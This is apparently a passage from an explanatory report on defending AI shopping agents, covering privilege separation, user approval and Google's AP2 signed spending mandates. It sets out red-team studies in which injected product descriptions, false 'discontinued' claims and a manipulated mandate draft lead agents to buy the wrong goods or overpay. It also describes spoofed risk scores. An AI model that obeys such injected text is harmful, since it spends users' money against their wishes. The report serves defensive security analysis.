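| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards did little, especially for Haiku and Opus. The improved ones stopped at least 80% of the attacks that had worked on each model. They also made more difference than the choice of model, since Sonnet 4.5 with improved safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 without them. But a 1.4% success rate still means that about one attempt in 70 succeeds.

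Safeguards were much less effective when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen. They lowered the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This was a different test, so the difference in results could reflect the harder setting as well as the attacker's persistence.

Anthropic now combines two kinds of screening in Claude Code, its programming agent. Detectors inspect material before it reaches the model, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. The company argues that an attack would have to defeat each of them independently, but that is true only if they do not share a weakness. The classifier may also be less useful for a purchasing agent, because ordering a competitor's kettle does not look dangerous the way deleting a folder does.

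### Separating the reader from the buyer

Training and detection both depend on recognising a bad instruction. Another approach is to design the agent so that the part with access to payments never receives text written by a stranger.

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses actions. The quarantined model reads untrusted pages but cannot act. It stores what it finds, such as an email summary, in variables that the privileged model can send to the user's screen or pass along elsewhere without seeing their contents.

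CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025), develops this idea. Suppose the user asks for the best-reviewed kettle under $50 from a particular shop:

1. The privileged model sees only that request and writes a short program. The program searches the shop, extracts each kettle's price and rating, picks the highest rating under $50 and places the order.
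2. The quarantined model reads the pages and fills in the prices and ratings.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks fixed rules, such as one that the delivery address must come from the user and never from a web page.

A review cannot add a step to the program, because the program exists before any software reads the review. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It also processed almost three times as much text, which raises the cost of each task.

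A fixed program is poorly suited to tasks that depend on what the pages contain. An agent choosing a kettle, for example, may need to read the reviews first. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model send the privileged one whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, but never free text. They also keep lists of values short, because a long series of numbers could spell out a hidden message.

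### The shopping test of type-directed privilege separation

Jacob and colleagues tested the design in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products copied from a real one. The agent, which used GPT-4o, received each of 500 shopping requests five times. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some. They added an injection to one randomly chosen review of the correct product to scare the agent into buying something else.

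In the defended agent, the quarantined model read each review and gave it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

| Task | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
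| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

In the shopping test, the defence stopped every attack with no visible drop in completed tasks. But the undefended agent already failed almost four in five requests, so the test could easily miss a drop that would appear with a better agent. The drop can be large when details in the text matter. In the bug-fixing test, the undefended agent fixed 123 of 180 bugs and the defended one fixed 81.

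The 0% for shopping also covers a narrower threat than it appears to, because the privileged model still received the rest of the product page as ordinary text. That text included the description, which sellers write on many marketplaces, so an injection there would have reached the model. A developer could close this gap by also converting the description into numbers and choices, but the agent would then have less information about the product.

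The defence also adds work, because the agent needs at least two models and a separate reading of every review, and the developer has to decide in advance which facts each kind of task requires. Deciding this for bug fixing took considerable trial and error.

### One kettle, reduced to numbers

Suppose the user wants a particular kettle for under $50, and the developer turns everything on the shop's page into a few permitted values. The privileged model might receive the following:

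| Permitted value | Honest page | Same page with an injected review | Page with false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00, but the shop charges 55.00 |
| Median support in reviews, 0 to 10 | 8 | 8 | 10, because of fake reviews |
| Requested model discontinued | False | False | True, though it is still on sale |

The injected review might tell AI shoppers to buy a gift card. No permitted value means "buy a gift card", so the quarantined model cannot pass that instruction on. The model may obey the injection and score that review 0 or 10, but one score hardly affects the median. If nine honest reviews score 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, the median is 8, and adding a tenth score of 0 or 10 doesn't change it.

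The software could not reject anything on the false page. A price of 40.00 is a valid decimal whether or not the shop honours it. Ten fake reviews scoring 10 would outnumber the nine honest ones and raise the median to 10. The false claim that the kettle has been discontinued fits into a single true-or-false value, and the privileged model may then choose the expensive "replacement".

An injection can also make the quarantined model report a false value, such as a price of 20.00. The privileged model receives an ordinary number and cannot detect the error. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent misinformation.

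The separation therefore limits what a hostile page can make the agent do. The agent can't buy a gift card or change the delivery address if no permitted value leads to those actions, but it can still buy the wrong kettle. Software could catch a false price by comparing it with the total at checkout.

### Asking the user to approve important steps

An approval step stops the agent before an action such as a payment and shows the user what the agent is about to do. It works with any model and at almost any shop. Approval takes the user a few seconds per purchase, and longer if they are busy. Having to approve every payment defeats the purpose of an agent that makes thousands of tiny ones.

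Nobody appears to have published a study of how often people notice that an agent has chosen the wrong product, or how carefully they check after months of correct orders. The best evidence comes from related situations, and it is not very encouraging.

In "Magic at the Marketplace" (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket customers to taste two jams or smell two teas and choose a favourite. They then secretly switched the samples and asked the customers to try their favourite again and explain the choice. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches. An agent's user can check a product name and photograph more easily than a taste, but may never have seen the alternatives, whereas these customers had made their own choice moments earlier.

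People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear. "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment that resembled searching luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If an agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong and the user approves 20 orders a month, the first wrong order will come after about four years on average.

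The closest evidence on how people handle repeated approval requests comes from programmers. Anthropic's "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice" (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That works for code because a programmer can usually restore it, but an interruption may come too late to stop a payment to a fake shop.

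The design of the request also matters. "Alice in Warningland" (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers have different users, but their warnings also looked different and took different numbers of clicks to dismiss. Some British banks reached a similar conclusion and stopped warning customers about a transfer just because it was large.

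This suggests that an agent should rarely ask the user questions, and should show what has changed when it does, such as "You asked for this model, and the order contains another one." Ordinary software should take those details from the checkout page, since a deceived agent would repeat the deception in its summary. Still, Willison, cited in VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6, argues that it is unfair to expect ordinary users to watch for signs of prompt injection.

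Approval at checkout also comes too late to stop some attacks. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract data through an indirect injection without the user doing anything. If a shopping agent leaked the user's address while reading reviews, the leak would happen before the approval screen appeared.

### How far to rely on a hardened model

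The first argument for more training is the speed of recent progress. On the same set of attacks, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Training also protects the agent at every shop, including those that never adopt a payment protocol, and does not require the developer to foresee which facts a task will need.

Low success rates can also make theft unprofitable. In the earlier example, each success earned the attacker $40 and each attempt cost $0.05. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attempt earns $0.04 on average, so the attacker loses money however long the merchant account stays open. At 2.87%, the attacker would recover the $500 account cost after about 455 attempts. The two rates come from different tests and the costs are invented, but they show why a fall from 3% to 0.1% could matter more than it seems.

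This argument is weaker for a seller who delivers real goods. If a kettle maker plants a review containing a prompt injection, each attempt costs it almost nothing, because agents come to the page by themselves. It also has no fake shop for an acquirer to close, so almost any success rate above zero makes the attack worthwhile.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Language models still receive the user's request and a stranger's text as one sequence, which supports that view. The published rates also come mostly from attacks that people wrote for other models or from automated attackers that the developers built themselves, and criminals will have more time to practise.

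Training a model to resist injections may do little against deception that contains no instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna followed 2.94% of indirect injections in OpenAI's tests, but it paid or gave up information on 11% of the tasks in ScamWorld. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer who looked only at the 2.94% would underestimate the danger from fake shops.

A well-hardened model may be enough protection for an agent that only recommends products, because the user still decides whether to buy. The case for planning around failure is much stronger when the agent has standing permission to spend. Even if only 0.1% of attacks succeeded, a service whose agents encountered a million pages with injected instructions would have agents following those instructions about 1,000 times, and the losses would depend on how much each agent could spend.

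## How signed spending limits work for agents

Even a well-trained agent may sometimes follow an injected instruction, so companies are also building ways to limit what it can spend when it does. One of the most detailed is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. The user approves a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy or pay, and ordinary software refuses any purchase outside the mandate's limits, whether or not someone has deceived the agent.

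In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. It also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, as described in Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

### Treating the agent as a possible attacker

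AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* starts from the assumption that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". It therefore treats every language model involved in a payment as a potential attacker, including the one in the user's own agent. This would apply even to a model that resists 99.9% of attacks. One practical advantage is that the spending limits still apply if an attacker finds a new wording that works, or if an update makes the model easier to manipulate.

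A digital signature protects the spending limits, which the agent must not be able to change. The signer uses a private key to calculate a code from the record of the limits, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the agent changed a limit of $120 to $1,200, the code would no longer match the record.

The designers accept that an agent may still be tricked into a bad purchase, but they want the checks to keep the worst possible result "strictly bounded".

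### The five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

- **The shopping agent** is AP2's name for the purchasing agent. It finds products, fills the cart and arranges the payment.
- **The trusted surface** is a screen where the user reads and approves the mandate, for example in a banking app. It must not rely on a language model.
- **The credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the user's payment methods. It releases a payment token only after checking that the agent has permission to pay.
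- **The merchant** prepares and signs the cart, and checks that the agent has permission to buy what is in it.
- **The merchant payment processor** checks that the token belongs to that cart and processes the payment.

The merchant, credential provider and processor may use language models to communicate, but ordinary software must carry out their checks.

Someone also has to vouch that the user approved the mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways. In the first, the user holds a digital credential from an outside company that the shops and wallets trust, and the trusted surface signs the mandate with it. In the second, the agent's provider signs after the user approves, so the shops and wallets have to trust the provider. The provider must keep its signing key where the agent cannot reach it.

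One company may fill several or all of the five roles. This makes the system easier to set up, but a break-in at that company could defeat several checks at once.

### Two mandates tied to one cart

The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open Checkout Mandate lists the shops and products the user will accept, and a closed one authorizes a specific cart. An open Payment Mandate sets limits such as a maximum amount, and a closed one authorizes a specific payment to a specific payee.

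Articles about version 0.1 of AP2 use older names. The intent mandate roughly corresponds to the open Checkout Mandate, and the cart mandate to the closed one. The Payment Mandate has kept its name, but its main purpose then was to show the network and issuer that an agent was involved.

A hash, a short string that software calculates from a larger piece of data, ties the payment to the cart. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find another cart with the same hash. The merchant signs the cart, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed cart.

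Suppose a thief copies the approval for a $95 pair of shoes and tries to use it for a $95 gift card from the same shop. The amount and payee match, but the cart's hash does not, so the payment fails. Dynamic linking, the European rule that ties an authentication code to an amount and a payee, would not catch this substitution by itself. The hash also lets the processor confirm that a payment belongs to a particular cart without seeing what is in it.

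### When the user approves the final cart

If the user is present, the purchase follows these steps, which come from AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent selects a payment method and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user, who approves it with a fingerprint or similar check. The trusted surface then has both mandates signed.
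4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks that the approved cart is still the current one and starts the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to that cart and processes the payment.
7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt, which reports success or an error and contains the hash of the closed mandate it refers to.

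AP2's designers note that an ordinary checkout can often replace this procedure, because the user sees the final cart anyway.

The mandates and receipts provide much of the audit record that banks have asked for. They can show what the user approved and what the shop agreed to sell. They do not include the web pages the agent read beforehand, so they may prove that the agent bought the wrong kettle without showing which review persuaded it. AP2 also leaves companies to decide how long to keep the records and how to use them in a dispute.

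### When the user is away

A user who wants the agent to wait for a sale cannot approve a cart that does not exist yet. The user instead approves limits in advance:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, and the user approves them on the trusted surface. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The user leaves. The agent later finds a product and obtains a signed cart from the merchant.
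3. The agent creates the closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the payment limits and returns a token.
5. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant, which checks the limits on goods. The payment and receipts then follow as before.

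A thief who copies the open mandates cannot use them without the agent's private key.

If a company's software does not recognise a limit, it must treat the limit as violated. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

### One pair of running shoes

Suppose a user permits an agent to buy one pair of running shoes, for at most $120, from either of two named shops, within a week.

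The shops, price and dates are easy to express as limits, but "running shoes" is harder because the product limit in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* matches product identifiers. The agent therefore has to find acceptable pairs of shoes first and list them for the user to approve. Companies can define a broader limit, such as a product category, but a shop that does not recognise it has to refuse the purchase.

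The open Payment Mandate contains the $120 maximum, the two permitted payees, the dates and a hash of the open Checkout Mandate. The agent might then attempt any of these purchases:

| Attempted purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A listed pair for $95 from a permitted shop | Passes | It meets every limit |
| A pair for $80 from an unlisted shop | Fails | The payee is not permitted |
| The $95 pair with a $20 gift card | Fails | The gift card is not on the product list |
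| A listed pair for $118, plus $7 delivery | Fails | The total is $125 |
| A second $95 pair the next day | Should fail | The user permitted one pair, but someone has to notice the first purchase |
| A poorly made listed pair for $115 from a permitted shop | Passes | No limit concerns quality |

The merchant and the credential provider both check the list of shops. A fraudulent merchant has no reason to refuse the sale, so the user's protection depends on the credential provider, which withholds the payment token if the shop isn't on the list.

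This protection begins only when the user approves the list. If a counterfeit shop deceives the agent before then, the agent can put that shop on the list, and every later check will accept it. The user's one chance to notice the unfamiliar name is on the trusted surface, when approving the list.

A spending limit cannot stop an agent from buying a poor product priced within the limit. For example, an instruction injected into a review might lead the agent to choose a poor $115 pair of shoes over a $95 pair. If the $115 pair is worth $60, the user has overpaid by $55, even though every signature and receipt is valid. AP2's limits therefore protect least against attacks that promote a product of the type the user wants, which were the most successful attacks in StakeBench.

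Tighter limits reduce this risk. If a user lists one model of shoe and sets the maximum just above its usual price, a dishonest seller has little to gain. But that user has also done most of the shopping, and the agent only has to wait for the shoes to be in stock.

None of AP2's standard limits covers the delivery address, so a manipulated agent could in principle buy the right shoes from the right shop and have them sent to someone else. Companies can add an address limit, and shops that do not recognise it must refuse the order.

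### The second pair

The second $95 pair meets the limits on products, shops, price and dates. It is wrong only because the agent has already bought a pair, and software that checks each purchase separately cannot detect that.

AP2 prohibits the agent from using an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, even though the agent could be the attacker. AP2 says that credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject the extra purchase, which in a technical standard means they are allowed to but don't have to.

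If nobody rejects repeat uses of a $120 mandate, the user can lose up to n × $120, where n is the number of purchases the agent can make before the mandate expires. Five purchases could cost up to $600.

AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests keeping the agent's private key in ordinary software, which checks each closed mandate before signing it. If the language model requests a second signature, the software can refuse. This works if the attacker has misled the model but has not broken into the software.

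The security document is less clear. One sentence makes the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which is the language model, responsible for not signing twice. This is probably a drafting error, but a developer who followed it literally would put the rule in the part of the agent that attackers can most easily manipulate.

The credential provider can add protection by keeping its own record of purchases. It sees only the payments it handles, so the record works best if the user also limits the mandate to one card.

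Repeated purchases need the same kind of record. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on how often the agent may buy and how much it may spend in total. If the budget is B and the agent has already spent S, the software should approve a new purchase of x only if S + x ≤ B. With a budget of $300 and $250 already spent, it should approve a $40 purchase but reject a $95 one. The software can't do this check reliably without a record of S.

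### What AP2 requires and what it leaves open

Companies that follow AP2 must carry out these checks:

- The merchant checks the cart's hash and the limits on shops and products.
- The credential provider checks the payment limits before releasing a token, and so does the card network if it is involved.
- The processor checks that the token belongs to the cart.

AP2 leaves other choices to the companies. Its designers recommend that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but they set no maximum lifetime. They also recommend letting users manage their active mandates. Each merchant can decide whether to accept unknown agents.

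Even a required check can depend on how a developer reads the documentation. The maximum payment is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but one of AP2's examples gives it as 100.50. Software that mistook cents for dollars could read a $120 limit, written as 12000, as $12,000.

A closed mandate may omit the payment date, meaning payment is immediate. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for the vendor's checking software, says that the program fills in the current date and checks it against the user's date limit. The vendor calls this stricter than AP2's own software kit, which suggests that the kit skips the check. If so, an expiry time on the open mandate would be the user's main protection against a late purchase.

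Shops can also choose not to use AP2. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping and checkout that Google supports, mandates are an optional extension. The agent and the shop agree at the start whether to use it. If they agree to use it, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the checkout to fail when either side tries to finish without mandates.

This prevents an attacker from removing the mandates halfway through a purchase, but a signed limit protects the user only if the agent has no easier way to pay. An attacker can still send the agent to a shop that never uses mandates. If the agent also has the user's card number, it can type the number into that shop's website, where the $120 limit does not apply. The magnetic stripe undermined American chip cards in a similar way.

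There is no field evidence yet of how well AP2 works. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine. They showed that manipulating what an agent reads before it signs can produce a valid mandate for a purchase the user did not intend.

Purchases without a person present are still uncommon. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch*, Visa's chief product and strategy officer reported in September that the vast majority of agent payment systems still kept a person involved (Forestell, 2026).

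### What other systems establish

Several other systems check different parts of a purchase by an agent:

| System | What it establishes | What a deceived agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is contacting the shop | Buy anything the shop sells |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | What the user allowed | Buy the poor $115 pair |
| Payment tokens in OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | Where and how much the token can pay | Buy a $95 gift card with a token meant for $95 shoes |
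| EMVCo's proposed Intent Services | What permission remains after earlier purchases | Waste the budget on poor products |

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures to let a shop recognise a legitimate agent. The shop then knows which company to contact or block if its agents keep causing trouble.

The American Banker opinion article *Banks need to be at the table* argues that agent identity should come first because permission, fraud control and liability all depend on it. It compares today with the early years of online shopping, when companies accepted card payments faster than they built ways to verify them. Starting with identity makes sense because a shop can hardly enforce an agent's permission without knowing whose agent it is. But most of the deceptions in the experiments on purchasing agents would work just as well on an agent with a verified identity.

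Visa has released its protocol. Mastercard has a related programme, Agent Pay, which uses payment tokens to link an agent to a particular cardholder. Both networks are also working with Ant International to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, creates a protected log of the actions a user has authorised an agent to take. It is compatible with AP2 and has the same basic limitation, because a precise record of what the user permitted does not show whether the agent used that permission wisely.

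In April, Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent and Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026). The alliance's payments group is using both to develop specifications for purchases by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Both may therefore change before they become a common standard.

**Limited payment tokens** put restrictions in the payment credential. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent create a cart and complete a checkout through the shop's existing systems. Its payment token can be limited to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The payment company enforces these limits even if an attacker fully controls the agent, but the token alone does not control which goods the shop sends.

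As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* described Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that uses this protocol, as available only to approved partners. OpenAI's newer Wallet uses card network tokens at ordinary checkouts instead.

Tokens designed for agents are further along than mandates. Forestell reports that Visa has deployed them and that more than 150 issuers are testing agent payments. Shops can accept these tokens without learning to read a new kind of mandate, which probably helps explain their faster progress.

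**Intent Services** address the problem of the second pair. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, proposed them in a draft framework on September 1, 2026. They would give companies involved in a card payment a shared record of what the user allowed, which the companies could consult and update before, during and after a purchase (EMVCo, 2026).

Suppose the user sets a budget of $300 a month, and the agent spends $200 through each of two wallets. Each wallet's total is below $300, but a shared record would show $400. If the first wallet had already updated that record, the second could check it and refuse the payment. If both payments arrived at the same moment, the service keeping the record would also need to reserve part of the budget while each payment went through.

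However, a shared record could reveal a user's plans to more companies, and agents might be unable to buy anything if the record stopped working. These risks seem easier to justify for a monthly budget than for a single pair of shoes, where a one-time token would be enough.

The public comment period on EMVCo's draft ended on September 30. Two days later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) described the framework as still in development. EMVCo may later add standard ways to identify an agent and to mark a payment as coming from one.

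These systems overlap, and merchants may have to support several. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. Until the systems work together, an agent comparing shoes at ten shops may find that only some of them can enforce all of the user's limits.

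## Security analyses of payment protocols, from chip cards to agents

Researchers can look for weaknesses in a payment protocol before criminals exploit them. They read the specification, work out what each party can verify, and try an attack on real or test equipment. They did this with chip cards and 3-D Secure after banks had issued hundreds of millions of cards, and they have begun to do it with AP2, which few people use yet. The attacks on the older systems worked without breaking any encryption, because the protocol failed to protect an important fact or to show it to the person paying.

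### A PIN check that the bank could not confirm

When a customer enters a PIN in a British shop, the terminal usually passes it to the chip, which compares it with a stored copy and replies that it is right or wrong. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) found that nothing authenticated this reply. A device placed between a stolen card and the terminal could report any four digits as correct without passing them to the chip.

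The terminal then recorded a successful PIN check, while the chip recorded that nobody had entered a PIN, as happens when a customer signs instead. The bank could not see this contradiction from the terminal's report, which mainly listed failures, so a successful check looked the same as no check. The chip's record often did show whether it had checked a PIN, but the terminal could not read that record, and the bank did not compare it with the method the terminal had used.

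The researchers carried out the attack at three real shops with a laptop and about $200 of parts, and a receipt read "Verified by PIN". A criminal would have needed a genuine stolen card that the owner had not yet cancelled. The attack did not work at cash machines, which send the PIN to the bank.

British banks generally held customers responsible for payments made with a PIN, so the flaw also affected who paid for fraud. In one dispute that Murdoch and colleagues helped with, the bank refused a refund because its records showed that a PIN had been used. The customer got the money back after obtaining the shop's receipts, which contained codes showing that the shop had accepted a signature.

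One possible repair was for the chip to include the terminal's record of the PIN check in the data it authenticates, so that the bank could compare it with the chip's own record. The researchers had seen only one card that requested this information, and replacing the others would have taken years. Almost three months after they notified the industry, no fix had appeared. In "When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results" (2015), Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues examined forged cards that criminals had used to exploit the flaw in 2011. The industry had introduced countermeasures by the time the paper was published.

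### A random number that proved too little

The chip calculates its one-time code partly from a random number supplied by the terminal, which should prove that the code was made for this payment and not an earlier one. *Chip and Skim* (Bond, Choudary and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways this proof can fail. The research began with a Maltese customer whose bank refused to refund cash withdrawals in Majorca. In the bank's log, the cash machine's "unpredictable" numbers rose steadily, because part of each number was a counter that restarted every three minutes.

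If criminals can predict the number, they can collect codes in advance. A dishonest shop could have a customer's chip calculate extra codes during a purchase, and an accomplice could use them at a cash machine the next day. To the bank, the accomplice's card would look like the real one. The industry's tests had required only that four numbers in a row be different, and a counter always passes that test. In a common version of the protocol, the code identified the terminal's country but not the terminal itself, so the stolen codes could work at any machine of the same type in that country.

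Better random numbers solve only part of the problem. The bank relies on a number that the terminal chooses, but the number was not authenticated on its way to the bank. Malicious software in a terminal could therefore replace a random number with the one the criminals had used to collect the code. The researchers knew of a dispute that fitted this pattern. A customer remembered making one small purchase at a shop, but the bank claimed there had also been six large ones.

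EMVCo tightened its rules on random numbers in April 2012. Almost two years after reporting the second flaw, the researchers could find no sign that anyone had fixed it. Banks could have detected many of these frauds afterwards, because the chip produces a final certificate showing whether it received the bank's reply. An earlier mathematical analysis of the protocol had missed the flaw because it assumed that the random number was always fresh and treated the terminal and the bank as one party.

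### A password form of unknown origin

Murdoch and Anderson, in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010), criticised the early version of 3-D Secure for hiding who was asking for the customer's password. The password form appeared inside the shop's page or in a pop-up window without an address bar. One of them traced the form to its web address and called his bank, which told him the site was fraudulent, but the address belonged to the company that many British banks had hired to run the service.

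Customers often had to register a password in the middle of their first purchase, sometimes by giving little more than a date of birth. Criminals copied the registration form to collect banking details.

Entering the password also showed only that the buyer knew it, not that the buyer had agreed to a particular payment. Murdoch and Anderson wanted banks to show the buyer the amount and the merchant, then ask for a code to approve that payment. The European rule on dynamic linking later required much the same thing.

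| Weakness | Fact that the protocol did not protect or show | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip payment without the PIN | Whether the chip had checked a PIN | Countermeasures in place by 2015 |
| Predictable numbers | Whether the code was new | Stricter rules from 2012 |
| Replaced numbers | Whether the bank received the terminal's number | None found by early 2014 |
| Early 3-D Secure | Who wanted the password, and for which payment | European law ties approval to the amount and payee |

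All of these facts existed somewhere in the payment system, so engineers could in principle fix each flaw by adding the fact to a protected message or showing it on a screen. AP2 already protects many such facts, including the contents of the cart. Most of the attacks in the three studies of AP2 targeted an earlier stage, when the agent decides what to put in the cart.

### Ten first places out of ten

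Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user asked for outdoor basketball shoes, and in ten ordinary trials the agent ranked suitable products first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description. In ten more trials, the agent ranked that product first every time, although every signature remained valid.

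In six of those trials, the winning product clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, it partly fitted the request, so the instruction's effect was harder to judge. The January 2026 study tested one model on one task, and with only ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 70%. The study measured rankings, and the user still had to approve the cart in this version of AP2.

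In a second attack, a dishonest user asked the agent for another customer's details and obtained them in 2 of 10 trials. Debi and colleagues recommend checking such requests outside the language model. Ordinary software can check whether the requested account belongs to the signed-in user and refuse if it doesn't, however persuasive the request is.

### Forty-eight threats and an $80 camera

Aviv and colleagues searched more widely in August 2026, this time in version 0.2 of AP2. They catalogued 48 threats and scored each one under up to five arrangements of the software, such as a single agent or a marketplace with many sellers. The score averages two numbers from 0 to 10 and reduces the result slightly, because nobody had yet seen these attacks in real use:

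score = 0.97 × (V + A) / 2

Each threat's score combines V, a standard measure of how serious a software vulnerability is, with A, which adds up ten features that can make an agent riskier, such as its freedom to act. False information that reaches the agent before signing has V = 8.3 and A = 6.5, giving a score of 7.2. Eight threats scored 7.0 or more, the threshold for high risk, in at least one arrangement. When eight outside raters scored a sample of the threats, 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original. This suggests that the method is consistent, but the scores do not estimate how often the attacks will happen.

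The researchers demonstrated all eight high-risk threats on their own test system. In one demonstration, a user who is about to leave asks for a camera costing no more than $50:

1. An update to the agent's instructions has loosened its rule for questioning changes to the user's limits.
2. The merchant's catalogue falsely claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The merchant's quoting software returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
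4. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid. The user sees both terms, accepts the explanation and approves.
5. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

The payment is within the signed limit, but a manipulated agent drafted that limit. To prevent this, Aviv and colleagues want ordinary software on the approval screen to reject any maximum above the user's original one. The demonstrated attack needed several weaknesses at once, including a user who accepted the higher limit. The researchers did not measure how often real users would accept it.

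Another demonstration exploits a flaw much like the missing PIN check. A thief with a stolen card runs a shopping agent, which sends the wallet and the payment processor a low risk score and a false message that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. AP2's reference software doesn't check where this information came from. The wallet or processor could prevent the attack by accepting the information only if a source it trusts has signed it.

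A third attack sends the agent to a look-alike service that supports only the older version of AP2, which lacks some protections against reused mandates. The agent can avoid this by refusing to continue unless the address exactly matches that of the correct version. The remaining two demonstrations exploited shared services that failed to separate one company's requests or customer data from another's.

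### Three attacks through a product listing

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, published in September 2026, Yedidel Louck, Amit Dvir and Ariel Stulman attacked the sample software that Google distributes with AP2. In their tests, the user was honest and the attacker was a merchant who could write product descriptions.

| What the merchant's text changed | Model | Successful attacks |
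|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| The contents, price or payee of the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Which listed product the agent recommended | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

The third rate comes from a newer model, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank the attacks. On the older model, the third attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time. Success rates also depend on how much effort the attacker puts into refining the attack. The researchers rewrote the first two attacks in three rounds, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 60% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 34% to 56%.

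The first attack exposes a label for another user's card, such as its type and last four digits, but not the full card number. It happens before any cart exists, so signed spending limits cannot prevent it. The researchers reported it to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix when they published.

### A false claim that leaves no mismatch

The third attack uses a false product description with no instruction in it. Suppose a shop lists the kettle the user wants for $40 and a similar one for $55, and the second kettle's description falsely says that the first has been discontinued and that this one replaces it. The agent acts on the claim and puts the $55 kettle in the cart.

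The shop did list the $55 kettle, the cart shows the listed price, the total is correct, and the money goes to the right merchant. If the user approves, the signatures are genuine too. In the missing PIN attack, the bank could have found the fraud by comparing the chip's record with the terminal's. Here all the records match, because the only false statement is about the other kettle.

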